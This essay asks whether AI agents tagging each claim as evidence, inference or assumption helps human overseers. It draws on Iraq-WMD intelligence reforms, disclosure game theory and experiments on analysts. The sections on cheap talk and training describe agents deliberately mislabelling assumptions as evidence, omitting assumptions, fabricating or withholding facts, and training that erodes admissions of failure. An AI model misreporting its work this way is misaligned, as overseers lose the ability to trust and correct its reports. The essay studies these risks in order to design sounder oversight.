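# Does making AI agents label claims as evidence, inference or assumption help human overseers?

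## What the tags are and what overseers are meant to do with them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running programs and calling other software, and then reports what it did and found. The overseer is the person who must accept, correct or reject that report. One proposal for making the overseer's job easier is to have the agent attach an epistemic-status tag ("tag" for short) to each claim, marking it as evidence, inference or assumption. The idea is older than language models. US intelligence agencies have for years required their analysts to distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgments.

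Overseers of long tasks need this kind of help because they cannot read everything. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that the evidence about an agent's choices is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, and that users never hear about some choices that matter. For example, an agent analysing data may drop incomplete records, which changes the population the analysis describes. Ordinary checks can miss such choices. Sun and colleagues made 500 small changes to software projects, each of which departed from the project's documentation while the existing tests still passed.

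### One report, without tags and with them

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks an agent why more patients missed their appointments in September. (The clinic is fictional, and so are its figures.) The agent replies:

> Patients missed 412 appointments in September, against 300 in August. That is a rise of 37%. The clinic replaced its reminder calls with text messages on 1 September. Bookings were steady. Patients say they are not noticing the texts. The switch to texts caused the rise. Going back to calls would bring missed appointments down to about 300 a month.

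Here is the same report under a tag rule.

| | Claim | Tag | What the agent attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients missed 412 appointments in September, against 300 in August. | Evidence | Booking system, entries with the status "missed" |
| 2 | That is a rise of 37%. | Evidence | Spreadsheet calculation on claim 1 |
| 3 | The clinic replaced its reminder calls with text messages on 1 September. | Evidence | Staff memo |
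| 4 | The number of bookings was steady. | Assumption | Nothing; the agent did not look it up |
| 5 | Patients say they are not noticing the texts. | Evidence | Front-desk log, eleven entries |
| 6 | The switch to texts caused the rise. | Inference | Claims 2 to 5 |
| 7 | Going back to calls would bring missed appointments down to about 300 a month. | Inference | Claim 6 |

Claim 4 is false. The clinic began opening on Saturdays in September, and bookings rose from 3,000 to 4,120. Patients missed one appointment in ten in both months, so the texts probably did no harm. The remark about bookings is dull and easy to overlook in the untagged version. The table shows that it is the only claim with no support and that the main conclusion depends on it, and the manager can look up the total in a minute.

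This example is a favorable case for tags because the agent identified the bookings as unchecked and disclosed this. If it had tagged claim 4 as evidence, or left the claim out and compared the two raw totals anyway, the table would have directed the manager's attention away from the mistake.

### The three categories

Evidence is a claim that reports something the agent observed or retrieved, with a pointer the overseer can follow. An inference is a claim the agent concluded from other claims. An assumption is a claim the agent accepted without support, often to fill a gap.

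Each tag calls for a different check. For evidence, the overseer follows the pointer and checks whether the source supports the claim. For an inference, they check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For an assumption, they consider whether it is true and how much of the report depends on it. It makes sense to start with the assumptions that support much of the report.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a similar scheme for agents that handle tasks such as email. "Alice sent you 3 emails" is direct tool output, and software can check the number against a record of the search. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the software can confirm only that the emails it rests on exist. The user has to judge whether Alice is worried. Basu uses the term "inference-as-fact" for the error of presenting the worry as though the emails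 had stated it. The scheme has no separate label for assumptions. It labels any claim with no tool output behind it "ungrounded", so the user learns that the claim lacks support but not that the agent needed it to complete an argument.

Inferences deserve more suspicion than they seem to, because an inference can be wrong even when every fact around it is correct. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that agents often join true fragments with a connection that none of the fragments establishes, then treat the connection as settled. An overseer who checks only the fragments will find nothing wrong.

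Some claims are hard to categorize, such as the paraphrase in claim 5. Suppose the front-desk log has eleven patients saying that they "got no reminder", which the agent paraphrased as patients not noticing the texts. "Eleven patients said they got no reminder" would be evidence, but the agent's wording is an inference with a source attached, because a list of outdated phone numbers would produce the same complaint. An overseer can test a claim by opening the source and checking whether the claim is there without adding a step. *Analysis*, a chapter of the US presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, makes much the same distinction between paraphrased summaries of reporting and judgments that draw inferences from it.

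The computed figure in claim 2, 37%, is harder to tag. Strictly, it would be an inference, because the agent derived it from claim 1. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, offer a better rule. They sort an agent's tools into observers, such as database queries and sensors; computations, such as sorting and filtering, which transform observations in a fixed way; and generators, such as other language models. Only results from observers and computations may count as observations. Under this rule, 37% is evidence if a spreadsheet or script produced it and the overseer can rerun the calculation. If the model wrote the number without using such a tool, the right tag is "inference".

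The rule matters most when an agent consults another model. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a "risk assessor" tool that passes a question to a second language model, gets back "High risk", and enters the answer in the agent's record as an observation. An "evidence" tag could then point correctly to that entry, but the entry would be only another model's opinion. Their paper is a conceptual argument without measurements. Their rule also doesn't cover the choice of what to compute. The 37% is calculated correctly, but it is the wrong quantity, because the manager needed missed appointments as a share of bookings.

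### Where the rule comes from

Histories of the rule for human analysts usually start with two intelligence failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq war. The complaint about assumptions comes from the Iraq failure. According to RAND, post-mortems on the 2001 attacks dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI and with how the FBI did its work.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and had biological and probably chemical weapons. They were wrong on all of these. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the error to a reasonable hypothesis, that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons, which analysts gradually came to presume was true. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, most agencies concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, because they could be used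 in centrifuges and because Iraq was good at hiding things. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. The covering letter to the Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) lists among the principal causes of the error a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

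In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee had already described a related fault, in conclusions reprinted by the Acronym Institute. It called the fault a "layering effect": analysts built assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainties forward. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* adds that many of the underlying assumptions dated from the early 1990s. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that carefully qualified conclusions in the classified estimate became flat assertions in the public one. That is a good reason to attach the tag to the claim itself, so that it survives copying.

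Tags might have helped prevent the error by showing policymakers how thin the support was. But an analyst who has come to presume that a hypothesis is true no longer sees it as an assumption to tag, and the commission found that analysts had a hard time stating their assumptions at all. A correct evidence tag also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Virtually all of the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named "Curveball", who was a fabricator. A false claim based on his reporting would have been correctly tagged as evidence, with a pointer to that reporting.

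Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, three months before the commission reported. Its section on analysis, in the text at FindLaw, has reviewers ask, among other things, whether finished products "properly distinguish between underlying intelligence and the assumptions and judgments of analysts". Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) later made this distinction a rule for the analysts themselves. FAS reported the first version, which Director of National Intelligence McConnell issued on 21 June 2007. Marchio traces several core directives of 2007 and 2008 to the act.

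The director's office, ODNI, replaced that text in January 2015 and has since amended the new version. *Analytic Standards* (2015) contains nine "tradecraft standards". They cover the quality of sources, the expression of uncertainty, the separation of information from assumptions and judgments, alternative hypotheses, relevance to the customer, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy, and visual material. Standard 3 is headed "Properly distinguishes between underlying intelligence information and analysts' assumptions and judgments". ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions.

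The tag rule for agents is stricter than the ODNI standard it derives from, which does not require a label on every sentence. The ODNI standard requires analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should then explain how their judgments would change if the assumption proved wrong. Claim 4 in the clinic report is an assumption of both kinds.

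### Tags, confidence levels and citations

ODNI covers uncertainty in a separate standard, which prescribes seven likelihood bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%), and asks analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgment. The separation is worth keeping because likelihood and confidence are matters of degree, while a tag records what kind of support a claim has. The clinic's agent might be 95% sure that bookings were steady, because they usually are, and only 80% sure of the missed-appointment count, because the export looked incomplete, but neither percentage would change the claim's tag.

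Some recent technical designs include such labels. In *PAGR* (2026), a document retrieval scheme, every statement is labelled base, derived or hypothesis, and neither a numerical score nor a language model's assertion can change a hypothesis to base or derived. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) separates a model's declared confidence from "grounded" confidence and cautions that its labels do not establish that a claim is correct.

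Hedging words are an even worse substitute for tags. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found markers of "performed" hesitancy at about twice the density in model-written text as in text by two groups of human writers (0.114 against 0.057 and 0.058). A "seems" or "may" in an agent's report is therefore weak evidence that the agent made an inference.

A bare citation shows the overseer where to look, but not whether the claim is in the source or builds on it. If claim 6 (the switch caused the rise) had a footnote to the staff memo, it would look just like claim 3 (the switch happened). The WMD Commission hoped that linked citations would let readers quickly tell paraphrase from inference, and they do for readers who open the links. Assumptions have no source to cite, but many harmless sentences don't either, so a missing footnote is an unreliable sign of an assumption.

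### What a tag rule might improve

The commission expected more transparent analysis to have several distinct benefits. Analysts who had to show their sources would work more carefully and be more accurate. Readers could verify particular statements and catch errors. An agency that stored copies of analyses with their sources could later find every analysis that relied on a report it had since corrected.

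With agents, tags can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An agent that has to write "assumption" next to claim 4 may go and look up the bookings instead, which improves the report and leaves the manager no error to catch there. The remaining errors are then the ones the agent failed to notice. These may well be harder to find, so the manager's success rate could fall while the reports get better. An audit trail can be useful even if nobody reads the tags at the time. The question in the title is whether overseers find more of the errors in a given report with tags than without them.

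Answering this question requires the detection rate, which is the share of wrong claims that the overseer identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that the overseer identifies as wrong. The table gives invented results for 100 claims, 20 of them wrong and 80 correct.

| | Wrong claims rejected | Detection rate | Correct claims rejected | False alarm rate |
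|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 8 of 20 | 40% | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Tags; the overseer investigates the assumptions | 14 of 20 | 70% | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Tags; the overseer rejects all assumptions unread | 14 of 20 | 70% | 28 of 80 | 35% |

Without tags, the overseer accepts 12 wrong claims, an error researchers call overreliance. In both tagged conditions that falls to six, but the overseer who rejects assumptions unread also rejects 28 correct claims, which someone must then redo. An overseer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so a study that reports only detection can't show whether overseers are checking better or just rejecting more. Nobody appears to have directly tested three-way tags on an agent's report, but the same caution applies to the most similar studies.

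## How much a tag could help in theory

Tags can raise the detection rate only if they track where the errors lie, the overseer uses them to decide what to check, and the checks expose the errors. Even perfect tags don't help an overseer who reads from the top until time runs out, or one who examines a false assumption and finds it plausible. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

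### Forty claims and ten checks

Suppose a report has 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and the overseer has time to check 10. Assume for now that checking a wrong claim always exposes the error. An overseer who picks the 10 at random finds 10 × 4/40 = 1 error on average.

With tags added, the agent marks 24 claims as evidence (1 wrong), 10 as inference (1 wrong) and 6 as assumption (2 wrong). The overseer checks all six assumptions and finds two errors, then uses the other four checks on inferences, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. On average, this finds 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 errors.

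Suppose instead that the agent tags the two wrong assumptions as evidence. The overseer follows the same strategy, finds nothing wrong with the four remaining assumptions, and spends six checks on inferences. On average, the overseer catches 0.6 wrong claims, fewer than if they ignored the tags.

| | Assumptions checked | Inferences checked | Errors found, on average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
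| Random checking | | | 1.0 | 25% |
| All tags correct | 6 (2 wrong) | 4 of 10 | 2.4 | 60% |
| One wrong assumption tagged as evidence | 5 (1 wrong) | 5 of 10 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Both wrong assumptions tagged as evidence | 4 (none wrong) | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 15% |

The general condition follows from the same arithmetic. Let the overseer make *b* checks in total, with *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ of them going to evidence, inferences and assumptions, and let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be the error rates under those tags. The expected catch is *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + *b*₃*e*₃. Random checking catches *b* × *e*, where *e* is the error rate of the whole report. So tags help when

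(*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + *b*₃*e*₃) / *b* > *e*.

Tags help only if they direct the overseer to claims with a higher error rate than average. The average here is 10%. Correct tags direct the overseer to claims with a 24% error rate, and bad tags to claims with a 6% error rate.

The accuracy of the tags is therefore a poor guide to their usefulness. In the bottom row of the table, the agent has tagged 38 of 40 claims correctly (95%), and the overseer would still do better without the tags. It matters which tags are wrong, because an agent that marked a few sound claims as assumptions would waste some checks but do much less damage. Only audits of real reports can show which claims agents tag wrongly.

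Tags are potentially worth more in long reports. If the agent adds 40 correct evidence claims to the example, random checking finds only 0.5 errors, while an overseer who follows correct tags still finds 2.4. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse this dilution for random checks, and ask how far a clean result should reassure the checker. If a report has *n* claims, *f* of them wrong, the chance that *b* random checks miss every error is

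C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. For the 40-claim report this is 30%. An overseer who began by thinking the report equally likely to be entirely sound or to contain four errors should be 77% sure that it is sound after ten clean checks.

Bad tags can also make an overseer overconfident. In the same calculation, if both wrong assumptions are tagged as evidence, the tag-guided check misses every error 40% of the time, so a clean result justifies only 71% confidence. An overseer who trusts the tags would probably feel much surer than that after checking every claim tagged as an assumption.

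Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the dilution on artificial reports built from FEVEROUS, a database of statements labelled against Wikipedia. When a report contained two wrong claims and five of its claims were checked, the chance of it passing rose from 22% to 88% as its length grew from 10 claims to 80. By their formula, a checker who starts at even odds that a report has no wrong claims and wants to be 80% sure needs 5 checks for the short report and 40 for the long one. The database's labels stood in for a perfect checker, so these figures show the effect of sampling and don't measure human skill.

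Checks sometimes fail, and they may fail most often on the claims that overseers would check when following tags, since an assumption comes with no source to open. Suppose checks always catch errors in evidence, but catch errors in inferences and assumptions with probability *c*. Following correct tags then finds 2.4*c* errors, while random checking finds 0.25 + 0.75*c*. Following the tags finds more errors as long as *c* is above about 15%.

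Time matters too. An assumption in the example is 3.3 times as likely to be wrong as an inference. If it takes more than 3.3 times as long to check, the overseer finds more errors per hour by starting with the inferences, other things being equal. (They often aren't, since an error that supports the main conclusion is worth more than one in an aside.)

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

The analysis so far treats the agent's tagging mistakes as accidents. But an agent that benefits when people accept its reports may have a reason to tag claims wrongly on purpose. Economists have studied that situation since well before language models existed.

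Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot directly verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives a small example. The sender knows a number, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and wants the receiver to settle on a figure 3/16 above it. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because the receiver's figure would then be 1/16 from the sender's target instead of 3/16. Exact reports therefore can't be credible, but a vaguer message, "one of the lower two" or "one of the upper two", can be if the four numbers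 have suitable probabilities.

A three-way tag is already vague, which is mildly encouraging. But Wolitzky notes that no message carries any information if the sender wants acceptance whatever the truth is and the receiver can only accept or reject. An agent rewarded purely for getting claims accepted would give each claim whichever tag gets it accepted.

A comparison can be believable even when an absolute statement isn't. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which good sells, so "this one is better" is believable, and saying it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, an overseer might learn more by asking an agent for its six weakest claims than by asking whether each claim is weak. This is speculative, and Wolitzky questions whether such results hold if the sender even slightly prefers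 one option to another.

Under verifiable disclosure, by contrast, the sender may stay silent but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller is silent, buyers conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller may as well disclose everything.

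An evidence tag with a pointer to its source is close to a verifiable statement, because the overseer can open the source and catch a false tag. This holds only if someone opens sources now and then. If nobody does, the evidence tag is also cheap talk, meaning a statement the agent can make freely whether or not it is true.

Overseers cannot check an assumption that they do not know the agent made. The buyer in Grossman's example can see the box and knows that there is a number to disclose, but a clinic manager reading a report that never mentions bookings has no sign that a claim about them is missing. In the model in Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman holds a known number of facts and may conceal any of them. He discloses them all because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify that statement for an agent's assumptions,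 since there is no agreed list of them. A form with fixed questions ("Did the number of bookings change?") would partly fix this by showing which questions the agent left unanswered, but it would cover only assumptions that somebody thought of in advance.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, in which case the salesman shows the most favorable ones. This is worryingly similar to an agent choosing what to include in the summary of a long task.

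Most reports mix claims readers can check with claims they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game built around such mixtures, which five language models played as senders and receivers in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. The senders had partly persuasive goals, and the receivers could do only limited checking. The senders shifted between fabricating checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out as the researchers varied what receivers could verify. Tighter checks on evidence tags could plausibly lead a badly trained agent to give fewer false pointers to evidence but leave out more assumptions. The receivers were also models, so the results don't show how well people would cope.

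### Training that punishes admissions

An agent needs no intention to deceive for its tags to go wrong this way. In reinforcement learning, developers sample many outputs from a model, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Suppose the scorer deducts *d* points for each admitted assumption, perhaps because raters find such reports unfinished. If the agent tags the assumption as evidence instead, it loses *p* points when a checker notices, which happens with probability *c*. Relabelling scores better on average whenever

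*c* × *p* < *d*.

The strategy that worked in the 40-claim example never checks claims labelled as evidence, so *c* is zero. If the agent loses any score for admitting that a claim isn't evidence, it does better by relabelling the claim as evidence. Over many rounds of training, the reports would drift from the second row of the table to the last.

Spot checks help. Suppose the overseer moves two of the ten checks from inferences to randomly chosen evidence claims. If the tags are honest, the expected catch falls only from 2.4 to about 2.3. A relabelled assumption among 26 evidence claims now has a 1 in 13 chance of discovery, so to deter relabelling, the penalty for a false evidence tag must be more than 13 times the deduction for admitting an assumption. It is easier to stop deducting points for admissions. Spot checks also do nothing about an agent that deletes the assumption altogether.

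There is some evidence on how training affects what models admit, although it covers failures, not assumptions. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to report its failures at an arithmetic puzzle and, in 20 separate runs, trained it further with rewards for correct answers only. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

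Part of the mechanism resembles the deduction *d*. When an answer fails, the training method penalizes the whole response, including the sentence that admits the failure. In a small pilot, Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty, and admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. But the penalty isn't the full explanation, because removing it did not remove the variation between runs. Admissions rose in ten of the original runs and fell in the other ten. Training that ignores honesty seems to make it vary randomly more than it steadily reduces it.

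The same experiments give a reason to make tags an explicit part of training. Feng and colleagues taught the model a meaningless polite phrase. Without a rule for when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. With a simple rule tied to a marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. A tag format would probably survive training just as well, but the tags might not stay truthful, because checking that a tag is present is much easier for a scorer than checking that it is correct.

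### How much to disclose

Even when an agent is honest, its designer must choose how much it tells the overseer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a method for making that choice and tests it on fact-checking. The method uses a function *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI assessment that the statement is true with probability *x*. Calibrated means that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true.

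How much to disclose depends on the shape of *V*. If the AI rates two statements 0.2 and 0.8 and the person learns only the average, 0.5, their accuracy on both is *V*(0.5). If they see each rating, their average accuracy is halfway between *V*(0.2) and *V*(0.8). Showing each rating is better when that midpoint is above *V*(0.5), which is true for every such pair if *V* is convex (curves upward like a bowl). *V* could curve the other way if confident ratings made people stop working. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people did better with a less precise AI signal.

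In the July 2024 experiment that measured *V*, 1,501 people each judged 30 FEVEROUS statements, with ratings from GPT-4o and a link to a web search, and earned money for correct answers. *V* was roughly convex, so full disclosure was the best policy for any statement left to a person. At *x* = 0.5, where the AI offers no guidance, people were right 62% of the time, which is better than chance but far less accurate than the perfect checker in the 40-claim example.

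When the AI was confident (*x* below 0.33 or above 0.69), participants did worse than if they had copied it. This was mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings, and to a small extent because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

A second experiment in September 2024 compared five policies on new participants. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest.

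| What people saw | Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |
| The AI's exact rating | People | 72.3% |
| One of three ratings: 24%, 57% or 81% | People | 72.5% |
| Only the average rating of the cases left to them | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.7% |
| The AI's exact rating | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.9% |

Three levels did as well as an exact number, which is encouraging for a tag with three values. But the participants saw percentages that the researchers had calibrated against known answers, whereas the word "assumption" comes with no error rate. An organization that keeps records of its past checks could supply one ("a third of this agent's assumptions were wrong"), which would bring the tag much closer to what Agarwal and colleagues tested.

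Their method also assumes that people respond only to the probability, not the wording. This leaves out that a tag can also show what kind of check to make. Researchers can test that part separately with oracle tags, which they set to be correct.

The results on effort give less support to the idea that tags redirect attention. Compared with people who saw no ratings, those who saw them spent about seven seconds less, out of a usual 48 or so, on statements that the AI rated above 0.75, but no more time on statements rated between 0.25 and 0.75. They did not use the time they saved to examine the uncertain statements more closely. The 40-claim example assumes that the overseer uses all ten checks whatever the tags show, but an overseer who can stop early may not.

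Most of the benefit in the table comes from choosing which cases people should judge. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its ratings on the rest added 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that tags would help more by identifying which claims are worth a person's time than by informing the person about each one.

Better models strengthen the case for sorting cases between people and the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, judged 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. Using the measured *V*, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's ratings and made every decision themselves. It would rise to 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of cases where they were expected to be more accurate than the model.

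## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst writes down the possible explanations of an event, lists the evidence, and rates how well each item fits each explanation. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the method, and agencies in the US and the UK promote it widely. Intelligence agencies teach many methods that nobody has tested properly, but several teams have tested ACH.

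ACH closely resembles the tag rule because it makes people give every item a label from a short fixed list, in the hope that they and later readers will notice weak reasoning. However, an ACH rating records whether an item of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, while an epistemic-status tag records what kind of support a claim has.

### How the method works

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe the eight steps of the version they tested. The analyst:

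1. lists all the possible hypotheses;
2. lists the evidence that bears on them;
3. draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rates every pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent);
4. removes evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart;
5. adds up the negative ratings in each column and provisionally ranks the hypotheses;
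6. checks whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else;
7. reports the conclusions;
8. names future developments that would support or undermine them.

The fifth step is odd because analysts ignore positive ratings and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with five items of evidence and two hypotheses.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
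|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

ACH ranks B above A, although four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a typical intelligence question is whether a particular country is building a certain weapon, and one conflicting report rarely settles that.

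The scores also depend on how readily an analyst uses the extreme rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All of them give A a score of −5. The first rates each of the three items −2, so B gets −6 and A wins. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, which makes a tie. The third is sparing with −2 and rates all three −1, so B gets −3 and wins. (Mandel and colleagues use this example but print the first and third outcomes the wrong way round.)

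One advantage of ACH over a tag rule is that it makes the analyst look for rival explanations. In the clinic report, the rise in missed appointments, the switch to text messages and the patients' complaints all fit the theory that the texts were to blame. They are also consistent with the clinic having booked more appointments. With no inconsistent evidence, both hypotheses would score zero, and the obvious next step would be to look up the bookings. The analyst still has to think of the second hypothesis, but doesn't have to notice that they have been assuming it was false.

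### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the main test of ACH on working analysts, Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 UK intelligence analysts, with 14 months' experience on average, into two groups of 25. One group took their organization's ACH training and then used ACH's eight steps. The other group trained only after the experiment and could work however they liked, although their instructions asked them to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

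The puzzle was about a captured man from one of four fictional tribes. The analysts learned what share of the region's population each tribe made up (its base rate) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Acanda were under 40. They also learned which characteristics the man had and that a truth serum had made his answers reliable.

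If the 12 cues are independent, these figures determine a correct answer. Bayes' theorem combines each tribe's base rate with how well the cues fit that tribe, and gives a 46% chance that the man is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. An analyst who handled all 12 cues perfectly but forgot the base rates would have put Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%, even though the Acanda are only 5% of the population.

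Neither group did well. The ACH users' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the control group's by 21, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The gap between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = .14). If the gap is real, a randomly chosen ACH user had a 62% chance of being less accurate than a randomly chosen member of the control group.

ACH users' probabilities were also no more coherent than those of controls. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average among ACH users and 154% among controls, again a difference that chance could explain (*p* = .13). The results give no sign of the improvement that agencies expect from ACH, though they are not strong enough to conclude that it makes analysts worse.

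ACH users were much better at one task, judging how useful each cue was. Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' ratings with "probability gain", which measures how much a cue improves the chance of naming the right tribe. Somebody who knows only the base rates should guess Dengo and will be right 45% of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises this to 58.5%, while learning whether he has a job raises it to only 45.5%. The correlation between analysts' ratings and the true gains averaged .68 with ACH and .17 without it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

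This knowledge did not help them. Among the controls, people who rated the cues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities (the correlation with error was −.42). Among ACH users, the correlation was only −.10. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and want to see it replicated. Their tentative explanation is that ACH has analysts work along the rows, one item of evidence at a time, and then combine the results using a crude scoring rule. Tags could similarly leave an overseer better informed about each claim but no better at judging the whole report.

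### What the analysts wrote down

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people. The two papers therefore report one experiment, and their agreement is not a replication. Some of the control group's totals below are smaller than 25 because some people's notes could not be classified.

| | ACH users | Controls |
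|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently to the evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

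The most worrying result in the table is the one for base rates. ACH has no step for them, and nearly all its users left them out, though the figures were on the page and half of the control group used them. Following a procedure can lead people to neglect whatever it doesn't mention. The tag rule has a similar gap, because no tag prompts anyone to ask whether the clinic's agent should have compared raw totals at all.

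On the other hand, 15 ACH users tested how far their conclusion depended on an assumption, much as ICD 203 requires, whereas only one control did. So an explicit instruction does get people to perform a step they would otherwise skip. But they were no more likely to pick the right tribe.

Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the controls did. The experiment therefore tests ACH as people practise it after a half-day course. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Also, 14 of the controls drew a matrix with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows without anyone suggesting it. The control group was therefore not relying only on intuition, and the results would barely show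 a benefit that comes from the matrix alone.

### Making judgments coherent and averaging them

Mandel and colleagues had more success with two statistical corrections, which they applied after the analysts had finished. The first makes each person's probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. This first correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. The second, which averages the corrected judgments of all 50, brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original.

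Much of the 61% improvement comes from pulling extreme answers towards the middle. An analyst who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, and Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. The study also used only one puzzle with one set of right answers, so the gain could be quite different on another.

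There is better evidence that the averages contained real knowledge. As Mandel and colleagues averaged larger groups, the average's ranking of the tribes moved steadily closer to the correct one, which did not happen when they averaged random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three people, so the method is practical for important questions.

ACH also seems to reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgments. In a later experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that the averaged judgments were more accurate before ACH, and that this advantage grew with the number of people averaged.

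The equivalent for overseeing agents would be to have three people judge the same report independently and pool their verdicts. This takes three times as much labor as a single check. The analysts in the tribe puzzle also all had the relevant facts, whereas three overseers who read only the agent's report will all miss whatever it leaves out.

### Messier evidence

Real evidence is seldom as tidy as a table of percentages, and three other experiments used something closer to what analysts see at work.

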